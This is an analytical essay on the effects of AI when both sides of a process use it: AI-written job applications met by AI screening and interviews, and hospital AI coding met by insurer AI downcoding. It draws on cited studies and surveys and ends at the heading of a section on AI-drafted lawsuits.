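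An earlier experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton also suggests that writing help can be harmless. They gave job seekers on another online platform software that suggested corrections to their writing. According to Cui and colleagues, the software helped job seekers find work without making employers less satisfied. Correcting spelling mistakes can make an applicant's experience easier to see, but software that writes the whole letter can hide how much the applicant knows.

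### AI on the employer's side

Employers can also use AI to write job posts. Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wiles and Horton, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, in which employers on a similar platform got AI help writing their posts. These employers posted more jobs but did not make more matches.

Extra job posts that don't lead to hires could waste effort in a way that Galdin and Silbert's simulation doesn't include. Suppose employers used to publish 100 posts and make 40 hires, and now publish 120 posts and still make 40 hires. If each additional post attracts 51 applications, freelancers send about 1,000 more letters for the same 40 jobs. The waste would be smaller if freelancers sent the same number of letters and spread them over more posts. AI would also reduce the time each wasted letter takes, but freelancers would find it harder to tell which employers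 mean to hire.

### From one platform in 2023 to the job market of 2026

Letters have probably lost value well beyond Freelancer.com, since the same thing should happen wherever a tool makes good letters easy to write and employers can't tell who used it. The 401 recruiters who graded the Dutch students' letters online couldn't tell which ones were written with help from the free version of ChatGPT available in early 2024, and by late 2026 applicants had far better models.

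The Dutch result might also be different with those newer models. In 2024, ChatGPT did little to improve the motivation section, one of the parts recruiters cared about most. If a newer model can write a convincing account of why someone wants to work at a bank, applicants who use it may get more interviews, and recruiters will learn even less from the letter.

Hiring and wages may not stay as steady elsewhere as they did on Freelancer.com in 2023. Employers there could turn to reviews of past work, while a firm that hires graduates has little to go on besides the letter. Even on the platform, many applicants had no record to show. In Galdin and Silbert's data, 71% of applicants before ChatGPT had never won a job there, compared with 84% afterwards. The platform also limits how many applications each member can send in a month, while many job seekers elsewhere face no such limit.

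Freelance platforms are also a small part of the labour market. Abbas Nejad and colleagues cite figures showing online gig work employed less than 1% of American workers in 2017. A bad choice for a permanent job can cost an employer a year's salary, far more than a bad choice for a $100 task, so employers filling permanent jobs have more reason to pay for another way of judging applicants.

When Cowgill and colleagues asked evaluators what they would use instead of written pitches, those who hired people chose interviews most often. Interviews may reveal more, but five one-hour interviews take ten hours of interviewers' and applicants' combined time, whereas all the applicants for a typical Freelancer.com job once spent a total of 43 minutes on their letters. If interviews replace letters, AI could save applicants some writing but still leave both sides spending more time on hiring.

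What counts as a good applicant may also be changing. Cowgill and colleagues assume that employers want people who are experts without AI, and Galdin and Silbert estimated ability from applications that freelancers sent before ChatGPT existed. An employer who expects a programmer to use AI every day may care less whether she wrote the letter herself. But the employer still has to find out whether she can spot errors in the AI's code, and a letter that anyone could have produced with the same tool won't help with that.

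## Hiring: AI screening of AI-written applications

Employers that receive more applications than their staff can read can also use software to screen them. Large companies had sorted CVs by keyword for years, but between 2024 and 2026 many began to use language models, which can assess a whole CV or interview an applicant by voice. A model may now determine whether a person sees an application that another model wrote.

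Much of the information about AI use in hiring comes from companies with something to sell. The press often quotes surveys by Greenhouse, a hiring software company whose chief executive recommends AI interviews as the answer to the surge in applications. Its surveys are a reasonable guide to what recruiters say they do, but weak evidence that the software works.

### Counting the applications

In June 2025, the New York Times reported that applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025), the Star's reprint of the story, describes a consultant in Utah who took down an advertisement for one remote job after more than 1,200 applications and was still working through them three months later. In September 2026, LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, gave a smaller increase of 30%, but he was comparing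 with the years before the pandemic, according to *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026).

The 45% is the growth in all applications over a single year. The 30% is the growth in applications per applicant over six years or more, as LinkedIn said when announcing its Hiring Assistant 2 software in October 2026. The total can grow faster than applications per person if more people are applying. Even if the whole 30% rise had happened in the year to June 2025, the number of applicants would also have had to grow by about 12% to produce a 45% rise in the total.

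AI explains only part of either figure, because jobs were also scarce. LinkedIn puts global hiring 30% below its pre-pandemic level. Suppose 100 people each sent ten applications and employers filled 100 jobs, or ten applications per hire. If those people now send 13 each and employers fill only 70 jobs, there are 18.6 applications per hire. The fall in hiring alone would have raised the number to 14.3, and the extra applications alone would have raised it to 13. People also apply more widely when jobs are hard to find, so some of the extra applications would probably have been sent without AI.

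Other companies report steeper rises. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, cites data from the recruiting firm Ashby of about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. Burleigh cites the employment platform Simplify, where job seekers sent an average of 45 applications in May 2025, up from 22 a month in 2024. Each company counts only its own users, who may not be typical.

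The rise hasn't been steady either. In October 2025, a LinkedIn representative repeated the 45% figure but put the rate at nearly 9,500 applications a minute (Caldwell, 2025, *Recruiters are ‘drinking through a fire hose’ of job applications, experts say*). That is lower than in June, perhaps because of the season.

### How many employers use AI

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring range from about half to nearly all, depending on which employers and tools they include. Stoller (2026) writes in *Robots screening robots* that nearly 90% of companies screen candidates with AI, but gives no source. Burleigh cites a survey by the consulting company Insight Global in which 99% of hiring managers said they used AI in hiring, though some could be using it only to schedule interviews. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) cite estimates in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that over half of US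 firms and 94–98% of the Fortune 500 use AI tools in recruitment. Some of the research behind these estimates dates from 2021, so near-universal use among the largest firms partly reflects older software.

AI interviews are newer. *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports on a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. In it, 52% said their employer already used AI interviews, and 73% said it either used them or planned to start within a year. In an earlier Greenhouse survey, which Walker cites, about 63% of US applicants said an AI system had interviewed them.

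LinkedIn supplies AI tools to both applicants and recruiters. *LinkedIn automates job application process for premium users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 LinkedIn gave paying members a tool that fills in applications and can add cover letters. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant then helps recruiters narrow down the applications, although Shapero says it doesn't reject anyone automatically. Like the platforms that bid for rival advertisers, LinkedIn can earn money whichever side is ahead.

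### When a model reads its own writing

Suppose two applicants have the same experience. One writes her own CV and the other asks GPT-4o to rewrite his. If the employer also uses GPT-4o to compare the CVs, the model will probably rank the rewritten one higher. Researchers call this self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own text above equivalent text from other sources. One explanation is that models can partly recognise their own style.

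*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this on 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common. The researchers had several language models produce new versions, then asked the models to choose between versions. After adjusting for the quality of the content, they estimated the bias against human-written CVs at 67% to 82% for the major models. These figures seem to measure a gap, with zero meaning no preference. They can't be the share of comparisons that a model's own version won, because the researchers also count 28% as a preference in another test.

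The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

An advantage like this disappears when everyone has it. If an employer shortlists ten of 100 equally good applicants, each has a 10% chance. If half of them use the employer's model and gain the full 60% advantage, they take about six places and the other half get about four. Once the other half switch too, everyone is back to 10%. Their switch benefits only them, and any subscription fees are an added cost.

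The simulation behind the 23–60% figure compared AI-written CVs with human-written ones, so it doesn't show whether applicants need to use the employer's particular model. When Xu and colleagues compared CVs written by different models, DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own over Llama 3.3's, but less strongly over GPT-4o's. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own. Employers can reduce a model's preference for its own CVs over human-written ones by telling it to ignore who wrote a CV, or by combining its vote with those of smaller models. These methods cut the preference by 17% to 63%.

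### Eleven writers and nine evaluators

By 2026, a more useful comparison was between applicants who all used AI, but different models. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this. The study matched each of ten real job advertisements, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, with 50 real CVs. Half of the CVs were a strong fit for the job and half a moderate fit, according to software that compares the meaning of texts.

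Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, 5,500 letters in all. Nine were commercial models that run on a company's servers, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run on a laptop for free. The nine commercial models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, four times each, in three ways.

| What the evaluator saw | Number of evaluations |
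|---|---|
| CV only | 18,000 |
| Cover letter only | 198,000 |
| CV and cover letter | 198,000 |
| **Total** | **414,000** |

When evaluators saw only the cover letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 below. When they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage for any writer shrank to 0.12 points. For comparison, strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderate ones when evaluators saw only CVs. Adding the CV also moved GPT-4o-mini from second place, 0.44 points above average, to slightly below average. The two free models ranked lowest in both tests.

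With the CV visible, self-preference accounted for more of what remained. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own. Pagan and colleagues also measured how much the choice of writer affected each evaluator's rankings. Showing the CV moved Gemini 3.5 Flash from the most sensitive evaluator to the least, but it made DeepSeek V3.2 much more sensitive.

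To test whether such small differences could lose someone an interview, the researchers had each evaluator rank the 50 candidates by CV alone. They then gave the top 25 candidates letters written by one model and the bottom 25 letters written by another, and counted how many fell out of the top 25. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates had letters by Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones had letters by DeepSeek V3.2. With the CV shown alongside the letter, an average of 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places across the nine evaluators.

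Even when everybody uses the same writing model, about two of 25 candidates lose their places, because scores vary and many candidates are close together. The 1.8 is in addition to these, so in the worst case about four of 25 are displaced, roughly half of them because of the choice of model. The usual effect should be smaller, because in a real pool of applicants it would be rare for every strong candidate to use the worst tool and every weaker one to use one of the best. For particular evaluators and pairings, though, the effect reached 3.2 of 25.

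Pagan and colleagues worry that people who can't pay for AI will use free local models and lose interviews without knowing why. The study can't separate the effect of running a model locally from the effect of its size, since both local models were small. Many people without a subscription would probably use a free online chatbot rather than install a model, so the problem may affect fewer applicants than the researchers fear. The candidates also hadn't applied for the jobs, and no human recruiter checked the scores.

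Pagan and colleagues measured 20 features of the letters, such as length, tone and readability, to see why some scored higher. In the letter-only test, closeness to the job advertisement raised scores nearly three times as much as the next most rewarded feature, and all nine evaluators rewarded it. On Freelancer.com, human employers gave tailored letters about half as much credit once anyone could produce one with a click. An employer who uses a language model to read letters may go back to rewarding tailoring, which human employers had learned to discount.

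### AI interviews and who gets hired

Interviews give employers information that applicants can't fully prepare in advance, but interviewing every applicant used to cost too much. If AI makes interviews cheap, employers could recover some of the information that cover letters used to provide.

The largest experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. About 70,000 people applied. The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and a standard test, and decided whom to hire.

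Of every 1,000 applicants whom the researchers assigned to a human interviewer, 87 received an offer, compared with 97 of every 1,000 assigned to the AI. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to be employed after a month. This suggests that recruiters weren't more lenient towards interviews they hadn't conducted themselves, since a lower standard should have led more of the new staff to leave early.

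The AI interviews covered more topics and drew more of the kinds of answers that usually lead to offers. In their updated version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no fall in the productivity of the hires. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, points out that only some of the hires had performance records. The jobs were entry-level and the follow-up was short. The experiment compared interviewers, so it can't show how informative AI interviews will remain if applicants start using AI to answer the questions. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

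*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) examines what an AI interview adds to a CV. Two of the researchers work for micro1, the recruitment platform that sells such interviews and collaborated on the study. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview, but only some of the recruiters drawing up shortlists saw the resulting reports. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone shortlisted, without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. Of the candidates shortlisted with the reports, 46% passed that interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted from CVs alone.

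CVs had become a poor guide to which applicants were best, because many had automated scores close to the maximum. Of the applicants who completed an AI interview in a second experiment, 21% had listed at least one required skill that they couldn't demonstrate at all. An outside programmer who checked 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether an applicant had a skill. In older data from the platform, the reports improved predictions of who would pass a final interview, and the improvement was largest for junior candidates, whose CVs are least informative. The 17-point difference in pass rates is therefore probably near the top of what employers can expect. It is also imprecise, because it is based on 140 finalists.

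Avery and colleagues tested recorded interviews, in which applicants answer set questions without an interviewer. They advertised technology jobs in the United States and had a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score the same recordings. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would be doing well in the job market a year later. Recruiters scored differently depending on the time of day and tended to let an applicant's first answer influence their scores for the rest. The AI's shortlists also included more women and more applicants from underrepresented minorities.

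These results suggest that AI can recover some information about applicants and sometimes use it better than people do. None of the experiments shows that employers now choose better than they did before AI-written applications, because the comparison groups also hired in a market where such applications were common.

### What applicants pay for an AI interview

In their second experiment, Aka and colleagues invited 25,536 applicants for one junior programming job to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview before a recruiter looked at their applications. A quarter of them, 6,403 people, completed it. At 35 minutes each, they spent a total of about 3,700 hours competing for 35 places in the final round.

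About 19 of the 35 finalists chosen with the AI interviews passed the last stage, compared with 12 of the 35 whom recruiters had chosen from CVs alone. Applicants spent around 530 hours for each additional finalist who passed, and the gain could be due to chance. The employer could have invited far fewer people, but it had little reason to, because the applicants put in most of the time.

Willingness to complete an AI interview may itself be a signal to employers. Five months later, 22% of those who had completed the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. Most had not got the advertised job, so Aka and colleagues think those who completed the interview were more serious about finding work. An AI interview can therefore replace some of the effort that AI removed from writing letters, but it takes much longer than a letter did.

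Screening can also put off applicants the employer would want. Avery and colleagues found that requiring a recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 53%. A live online interview cut it by 20%, but they invited only 94 people to live interviews. Recorded interviews deterred many of the best-qualified applicants, and women more than men. People thought the process was less fair and expected more competition. In an online experiment, *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026) found a similar reaction to evaluation by a language model, even when a person was also involved.

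Yet when Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose, 78% picked the AI, and only 5% of those it interviewed ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. The interviews usually took about ten minutes, and applicants could often start immediately. Applicants' attitudes may depend as much on how long an interview takes and what happens afterwards as on who asks the questions. In another Greenhouse survey, of 2,832 job seekers, candidates would accept AI interviews if there were clear rules and a person reviewed the results, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026).

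### What employers pay, and whom they miss

AI interviews don't necessarily speed up hiring. In the Philippine experiment, applicants reached the interview sooner, but recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide, compared with 2.6 days after conducting interviews themselves. The whole process took 22 days with AI interviews and 19 with human ones, a difference that may be due to chance. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI one between $1.30 and $3.03, so the saving there is small or negative. Where wages are high, a human interview costs about $6.37 and AI is clearly cheaper.

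Hiring has slowed across the market. The large job site Indeed told Walker that filling a job takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic. Greenhouse says the average US role takes 62 days to fill and that only three in 100 applications reach an interview. It also estimates that employers aren't actively trying to fill 18–22% of the jobs they advertise, so some applications never had a chance.

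In the November 2026 Greenhouse survey, 90% of recruiters believed they had turned away genuine candidates because an application seemed fake or AI-generated, and 34% said they often did so. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 89% of those in the UK and Ireland believed they had done this.

The 90% is a share of recruiters, not applicants. A recruiter who made one such mistake among thousands of applications counts the same as one who makes them every day. Recruiters also rarely learn whether someone they rejected was real, so their guesses may be too high or too low. The survey is better evidence that recruiters distrust what they read, which creates extra work. In response to the surge in applications, 57% said they had added another human interview.

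### Testing the "doom loop"

In November 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, describing an "AI doom loop". Job seekers use AI to send more applications, so employers use AI to filter them, which makes job seekers send even more. A career coach told Stoller that it was an arms race "that no one wins". Indeed's chief executive called the situation a "vicious cycle" in September 2026 (Fore, 2026).

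The evidence for the first half of the loop is fairly good. AI makes applications easier to write, their number has grown, and many employers say they adopted AI interviews to cope. The weak job market makes it hard to tell how much of the growth is due to AI, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

There is much less evidence for the reverse effect, that AI screening leads people to send more applications. If screening halves the chance that an application succeeds, a job seeker who wants the same overall chance of finding work must send about twice as many. But some people will give up instead, as the discouraged side does in a Tullock contest. AI interviews can also reduce applications directly, since most people in the micro1 experiment dropped out when they had to do one. They may have used the time to apply elsewhere, but Aka and colleagues didn't track that.

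With AI interviews, PSG filled more jobs with people who stayed at least a month, and applicants rated the interviews about as highly as human ones. The claim that no one wins is therefore too strong. An employer could gain while the market as a whole gets worse, for instance by hiring people its competitors would otherwise have hired, but nobody has shown that this is happening.

A job site could test the loop by introducing AI screening in some randomly chosen cities. If the theory is right, job seekers there should send more applications in total, including to employers that don't use AI screening. To show that both sides lose, the site would also have to record how many hours applicants and recruiters spend, how long jobs stay open and how well new employees do. The next recovery in hiring will offer a rougher test. If applications per person fall once jobs are easier to find, scarcity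 was probably driving much of the increase, but if they keep rising, the doom loop will be a more convincing explanation.

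## Health insurance claims: hospital and insurer AI

In American health care, one extra diagnosis on a hospital's claim can cost an insurer thousands of dollars, so the insurer has a direct reason to counter the hospital's software with its own. Hospitals and insurers publish competing figures, and most of the numbers come from parties with money at stake.

### From a visit to a payment

After seeing a patient, a doctor writes a note about the illness and the treatment. The hospital or clinic turns the note into billing codes and sends them to the insurer as a claim. The insurer pays the claim, reduces it or denies it, and the hospital or the patient can appeal. For some treatments, the doctor must get the insurer's approval beforehand, which is called prior authorization.

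| Stage | Hospital's or clinic's AI | Insurer's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Fills in forms and argues that the treatment is necessary | Sorts requests and advises reviewers |
| Note | Listens to the consultation and drafts the note | |
| Coding | Searches the records for billable diagnoses | |
| Decision on the claim | Predicts a denial before the claim goes out | Looks for codes that seem too high |
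| Appeal | Drafts the appeal | Checks the appeal against the policy |

The codes on a claim determine how much the insurer pays. Insurers usually pay for a hospital stay by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of similar cases with its own rate, and the rate rises if the claim lists a serious enough complication. Office visits are billed at five levels, and level 5 pays the most. The higher rates exist because sicker patients usually need more care, but a hospital that finds a second diagnosis in the patient's records can earn more for the same treatment.

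Coding software does that search, and AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes, give it more text to search. *Policy brief*, an article on AI scribes, reports that their makers first sold them as relief for overworked doctors and now also promise more revenue. One company gives its scribe away, so others have to compete on what their products do after transcription.

Other software helps hospitals avoid denials before they send a claim. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that estimates the chance of a denial and suggests changes that would lower it. In one example, a strong predictor is how long the insurer took to process the claim. A hospital can't know this before it sends the claim, so the tool may be less accurate in practice than in tests.

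### Disputes over automated denials

The public dispute over AI in health insurance claims began with insurers' software. In November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm for decisions about care after a hospital stay. The patients had Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover mostly older people. The plaintiffs allege the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time. Patients also sued the insurer Humana for allegedly using nH Predict to overrule doctors and end rehabilitation early, according to *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (2025).

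These are still allegations. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the UnitedHealth case has survived a major challenge and that the company has had to hand over internal information.

In October 2024, staff of a Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for post-hospital care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating its reviews in those years, but the figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong or how many the software caused.

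A Medicare rule that took effect in January 2024 required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, so a prediction based on similar patients wasn't enough to justify a denial. A California law that took effect a year later required a doctor or another qualified professional to make any denial on medical grounds. Such rules establish who is responsible for a denial, but a reviewer who sees the software's recommendation first may simply follow it.

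Another federal rule requires most government-funded plans to answer urgent requests for prior authorization within 72 hours and others within seven days. By January 2027, they must also let doctors' software look up the requirements and receive decisions. The rule covers how insurers exchange information but not what they count as necessary care, according to an investor cited in *Administrative AI* (2026). The Peterson Health Technology Institute, an independent evaluator, based that report on a workshop with executives from hospitals, insurers and technology companies. Medicare is testing AI-assisted prior authorization in its traditional programme for a few services with a high risk of waste.

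By 2026, the argument had turned to hospitals' billing. Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency responsible for Medicare, said in September that AI would be "inflationary" in the short term because it would "turbocharge" billing (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

### Higher codes after AI note-taking

Researchers at UCSF, a university health system in San Francisco, compared billing by 698 of its doctors who adopted AI scribes with billing by 867 who didn't (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*). They used records of 1.2 million visits and measured billing in relative value units, the points Medicare uses to price doctors' services. Adopters' billing rose by 1.81 units a week relative to the others, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare rates. Insurers denied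 adopters' claims no more often than before.

Higher codes may explain only a small part of that increase, because adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week. If a visit is worth about two units, the extra visits account for 1.6 of the 1.81 units, and most of the extra money paid for additional care. The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so other differences between the groups may have affected the result. Holmgren told Healthcare Brew that the sums were modest because large health systems don't make most of their money from office visits.

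Vendors promise larger revenue gains. PHTI cites a case study of a scribe made by Suki, in which one hospital system billed more visits at levels 4 and 5 and earned an extra $1,004 a month per provider, four times the UCSF figure. Trilliant Health, a market-data company, also found more high-level codes at six large health systems after they adopted scribes. In *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, Trilliant attributes the increase mostly to better documentation. Coding intensity is the industry term for how often, and to what degree, hospitals bill for more complex cases.

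The insurers' evidence is about hospital stays, where each code is worth more. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) covers claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers between April 2022 and March 2025. The share of stays with a complication on the claim rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

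They looked most closely at anaemia caused by blood loss in childbirth. Hospitals with the fastest growth in this diagnosis recorded it in 4.0% of maternity stays at the start and 12.3% at the end, while the share of stays with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Not every patient with anaemia needs a transfusion, so this doesn't prove the diagnoses were false. But the other hospitals recorded anaemia in about 8% of stays throughout. If the fast-growing group had only been correcting incomplete records, its rate should have stopped near 8%, after about half of the actual increase.

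One insurer audited a hospital system where the rate of this diagnosis among maternity patients had jumped from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases it checked met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of maternity patients had the condition. The hospital system may have found some genuine cases it used to miss, but it also billed for many more that weren't genuine.

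Wennberg and colleagues estimate that coding intensity caused about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024. They compared what insurers paid with what they would have paid if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–23 level. This method attributes the whole change in that share to coding, including any part due to sicker patients. Complex coding was also rising in the 2010s, before generative AI. The researchers inferred AI's role from the timing and vendors' announcements, without checking which hospitals used it.

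The American Hospital Association replies that patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved out of hospitals. The evidence in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) includes a 5% rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals' DRG codes determine that index, so more aggressive coding would raise it too.

Estimates of how much AI-enabled coding adds to health spending depend on who makes them and what they include. In March 2026, BCBSA, the national association of Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, estimated that about $2.3 billion of spending nationwide "may be tied" to it. *Payer study* (2026), from the hospital finance managers' association HFMA, quotes a hospital-side expert who credits better documentation. In September, BCBSA estimated that complex coding had cost its member insurers an extra $942 million between 2023 and 2025. About 70%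 of that came from secondary diagnoses, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that a BCBSA executive conceded there "may be an element of correct coding" in the rise, but thought upcoding (billing for more than the facts support) more likely.

Insurers and hospitals disagree more about why coding intensity has risen than about whether it has. Both sides agreed at PHTI's workshop that it had increased, Axios reports. In a PwC survey, nearly 70% of insurers named hospitals' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends raising costs (Olsen, 2026, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*). Labour and supplies still account for more of the increase in costs (Fortune, 2026).

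### Insurers cut the codes

Some insurers have responded by downcoding, which means paying a claim as if it had a lower code. Their software flags codes that don't seem to match the notes, and doctors who bill more high-level visits than others with similar patients. The AHA says insurers often cut payments without reading the records and then reverse the decision on appeal. In 2026, legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict AI downcoding, and several insurers paused or withdrew their policies after doctors and state regulators objected.

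An across-the-board cut also lowers payments to hospitals that never raised their codes. Suppose two hospitals each bill an insurer $100 million a year. One adopts AI and bills $105 million for the same care, so the insurer cuts all payments by 2.4% to bring its spending back to about $200 million. The first hospital now receives $102.5 million and the second $97.6 million. The second can recover its loss by buying the same software, so it faces the same adoption dilemma. PHTI warns that hospitals without these tools tend to be small, rural or independent.

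Insurers behave much as hospitals do when the government is paying. Medicare pays Medicare Advantage insurers more for patients with more diagnoses, and the insurers keep the money whatever care the patients receive. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026) puts the cost of insurers' upcoding at tens of billions of dollars a year. The AHA cites a 2025 estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. That is far more than the insurers blame on hospitals' AI, though upcoding is much older than AI tools.

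### One claim from code to final payment

A woman gives birth in hospital. The insurer's rate for her stay is $10,000, or $13,000 with a complication. The hospital's software notices a low blood count in her laboratory results and adds anaemia to the claim. The insurer's software finds no transfusion and pays the lower rate. The hospital appeals, and a reviewer at the insurer accepts the diagnosis. With invented but plausible costs, the dispute looks like this:

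| Step | Total paid so far | Cost to hospital | Cost to insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital adds the diagnosis and claims $13,000 | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| Insurer checks the claim and pays the lower rate | $10,000 | $0 | $30 |
| Hospital appeals | $10,000 | $100 | $0 |
| Insurer reviews the appeal and pays the rest | $13,000 | $0 | $150 |
| **Total** | **$13,000** | **$120** | **$180** |

Without the extra diagnosis, the hospital would have received $10,000. The $3,000 difference is a transfer, but the $300 the two sides spent on software and staff time can't be recovered. They would have spent it even if the appeal had failed and the hospital had received no extra money. If the patient's plan makes her pay 20% of the bill, $600 of the transfer comes from her.

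At $100 per appeal, the hospital gains on average from any appeal with more than a 3.3% chance of success. If AI cuts the cost to $10, that threshold falls to 0.33%. The insurer would still spend $150 on each appeal, so it would soon want to automate its reviews too.

The insurer can also profit from cuts it would lose on appeal. Suppose it cuts ten such claims and hospitals appeal five of them and win every time. The insurer spends $1,050 on checks and reviews and keeps $15,000 from the other five. If cheap AI appeals lead hospitals to contest all ten, the cuts save the insurer nothing and cost it $1,800. It then has reason to stop making them, so an appeal tool could reduce the total amount of work.

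### When a better record still costs too much

Makers of coding tools say they correct years of incomplete records (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). If the woman did have anaemia that needed care, $13,000 was the right payment under the insurer's rules and cutting it was a mistake. Accurate records can also direct money to hospitals whose patients are harder to treat.

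But even if auditors removed every false diagnosis, accurate codes could still make insurers pay too much. Suppose the higher rate is $13,000 because the 20 patients with a recorded complication cost that much to treat on average. AI then correctly finds 20 milder cases that cost $10,500 each. The average cost falls to $11,750, but the insurer keeps paying $13,000 for each of the 40 patients until somebody revises the rate. Participants in PHTI's workshop generally supported adjusting prices for this reason.

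### Which appeals correct a wrong denial

Insurers initially deny about one in ten prior authorization requests, according to PHTI. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal only 12% of these denials, and 82% of those appeals succeed. Patients appeal denied claims even less often. In 2023, insurers selling through HealthCare.gov denied about 19% of in-network claims, according to federal data, and patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials.

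The 82% success rate for appeals probably overstates the share of all denials that are wrong, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some successful appeals only supply a missing document. Suppose AI made it easy to appeal all of 100 denials instead of 12, and the additional 88 appeals succeeded half as often, or 41% of the time. Another 36 patients would get approval. PHTI estimates that each round of prior authorization costs the insurer $40–50 and the doctor's side $20–30. If an appeal costs the same, each extra approval would cost about $150–200, which is cheap for a treatment the patient needs.

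Those approvals matter more than a dispute over a finished hospital stay, because a patient whose request fails may go without treatment. Prior authorization can also prevent treatment that isn't worth its cost, and PHTI cites estimates that it cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5%. An appeal tool that got every request approved would eliminate that saving, and some real resources would go into unnecessary care.

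Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024. If each decision took one round, at a combined cost of $60 to $80 for both sides, the total would be between $3 billion and $4 billion. AI could reduce the cost of a round, but participants in PHTI's workshop described "bot wars" in which automated messages multiply the exchanges over a single request. If AI halves the cost of a round and the number of rounds triples, the total cost rises by half.

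PHTI has found no evidence yet that these tools reduce the average cost per claim once the price of the AI is included. National figures are too broad to show whether they do. The AHA puts administrative spending at more than $1 trillion a year, and PHTI cites an estimate of $266 billion for the part wasted on administrative complexity. Neither figure measures how much hospitals and insurers now pay for AI to use against each other.

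Software that both sides share has a better chance of saving money. Optum, which belongs to the same company as UnitedHealthcare, tested a system with the Cleveland Clinic that checks requests for drugs in advance. Optum reported 68% fewer denials for missing information and 88% fewer appeals. Such systems can also show a doctor who requests 18 sessions of physiotherapy that the insurer would approve 12 immediately. Optum's results are self-reported, and extending them will be difficult because insurers' rules differ so much. Of more than 5,000 procedures that need prior authorization from at least one of four large insurers, only 3% need it from all four.

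## Courts: AI-drafted lawsuits and the cost of answering them

Hospitals and insurers employed people to write appeals and refusals long before they had AI. People who sue without a lawyer, known as self-represented or pro se litigants, have had to do all the writing themselves, and many people with a grievance never sue. A chatbot can now do much of that writing, but the other side still has to reply, and a judge has to read what both sides file.

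### Why the share stayed at 11%

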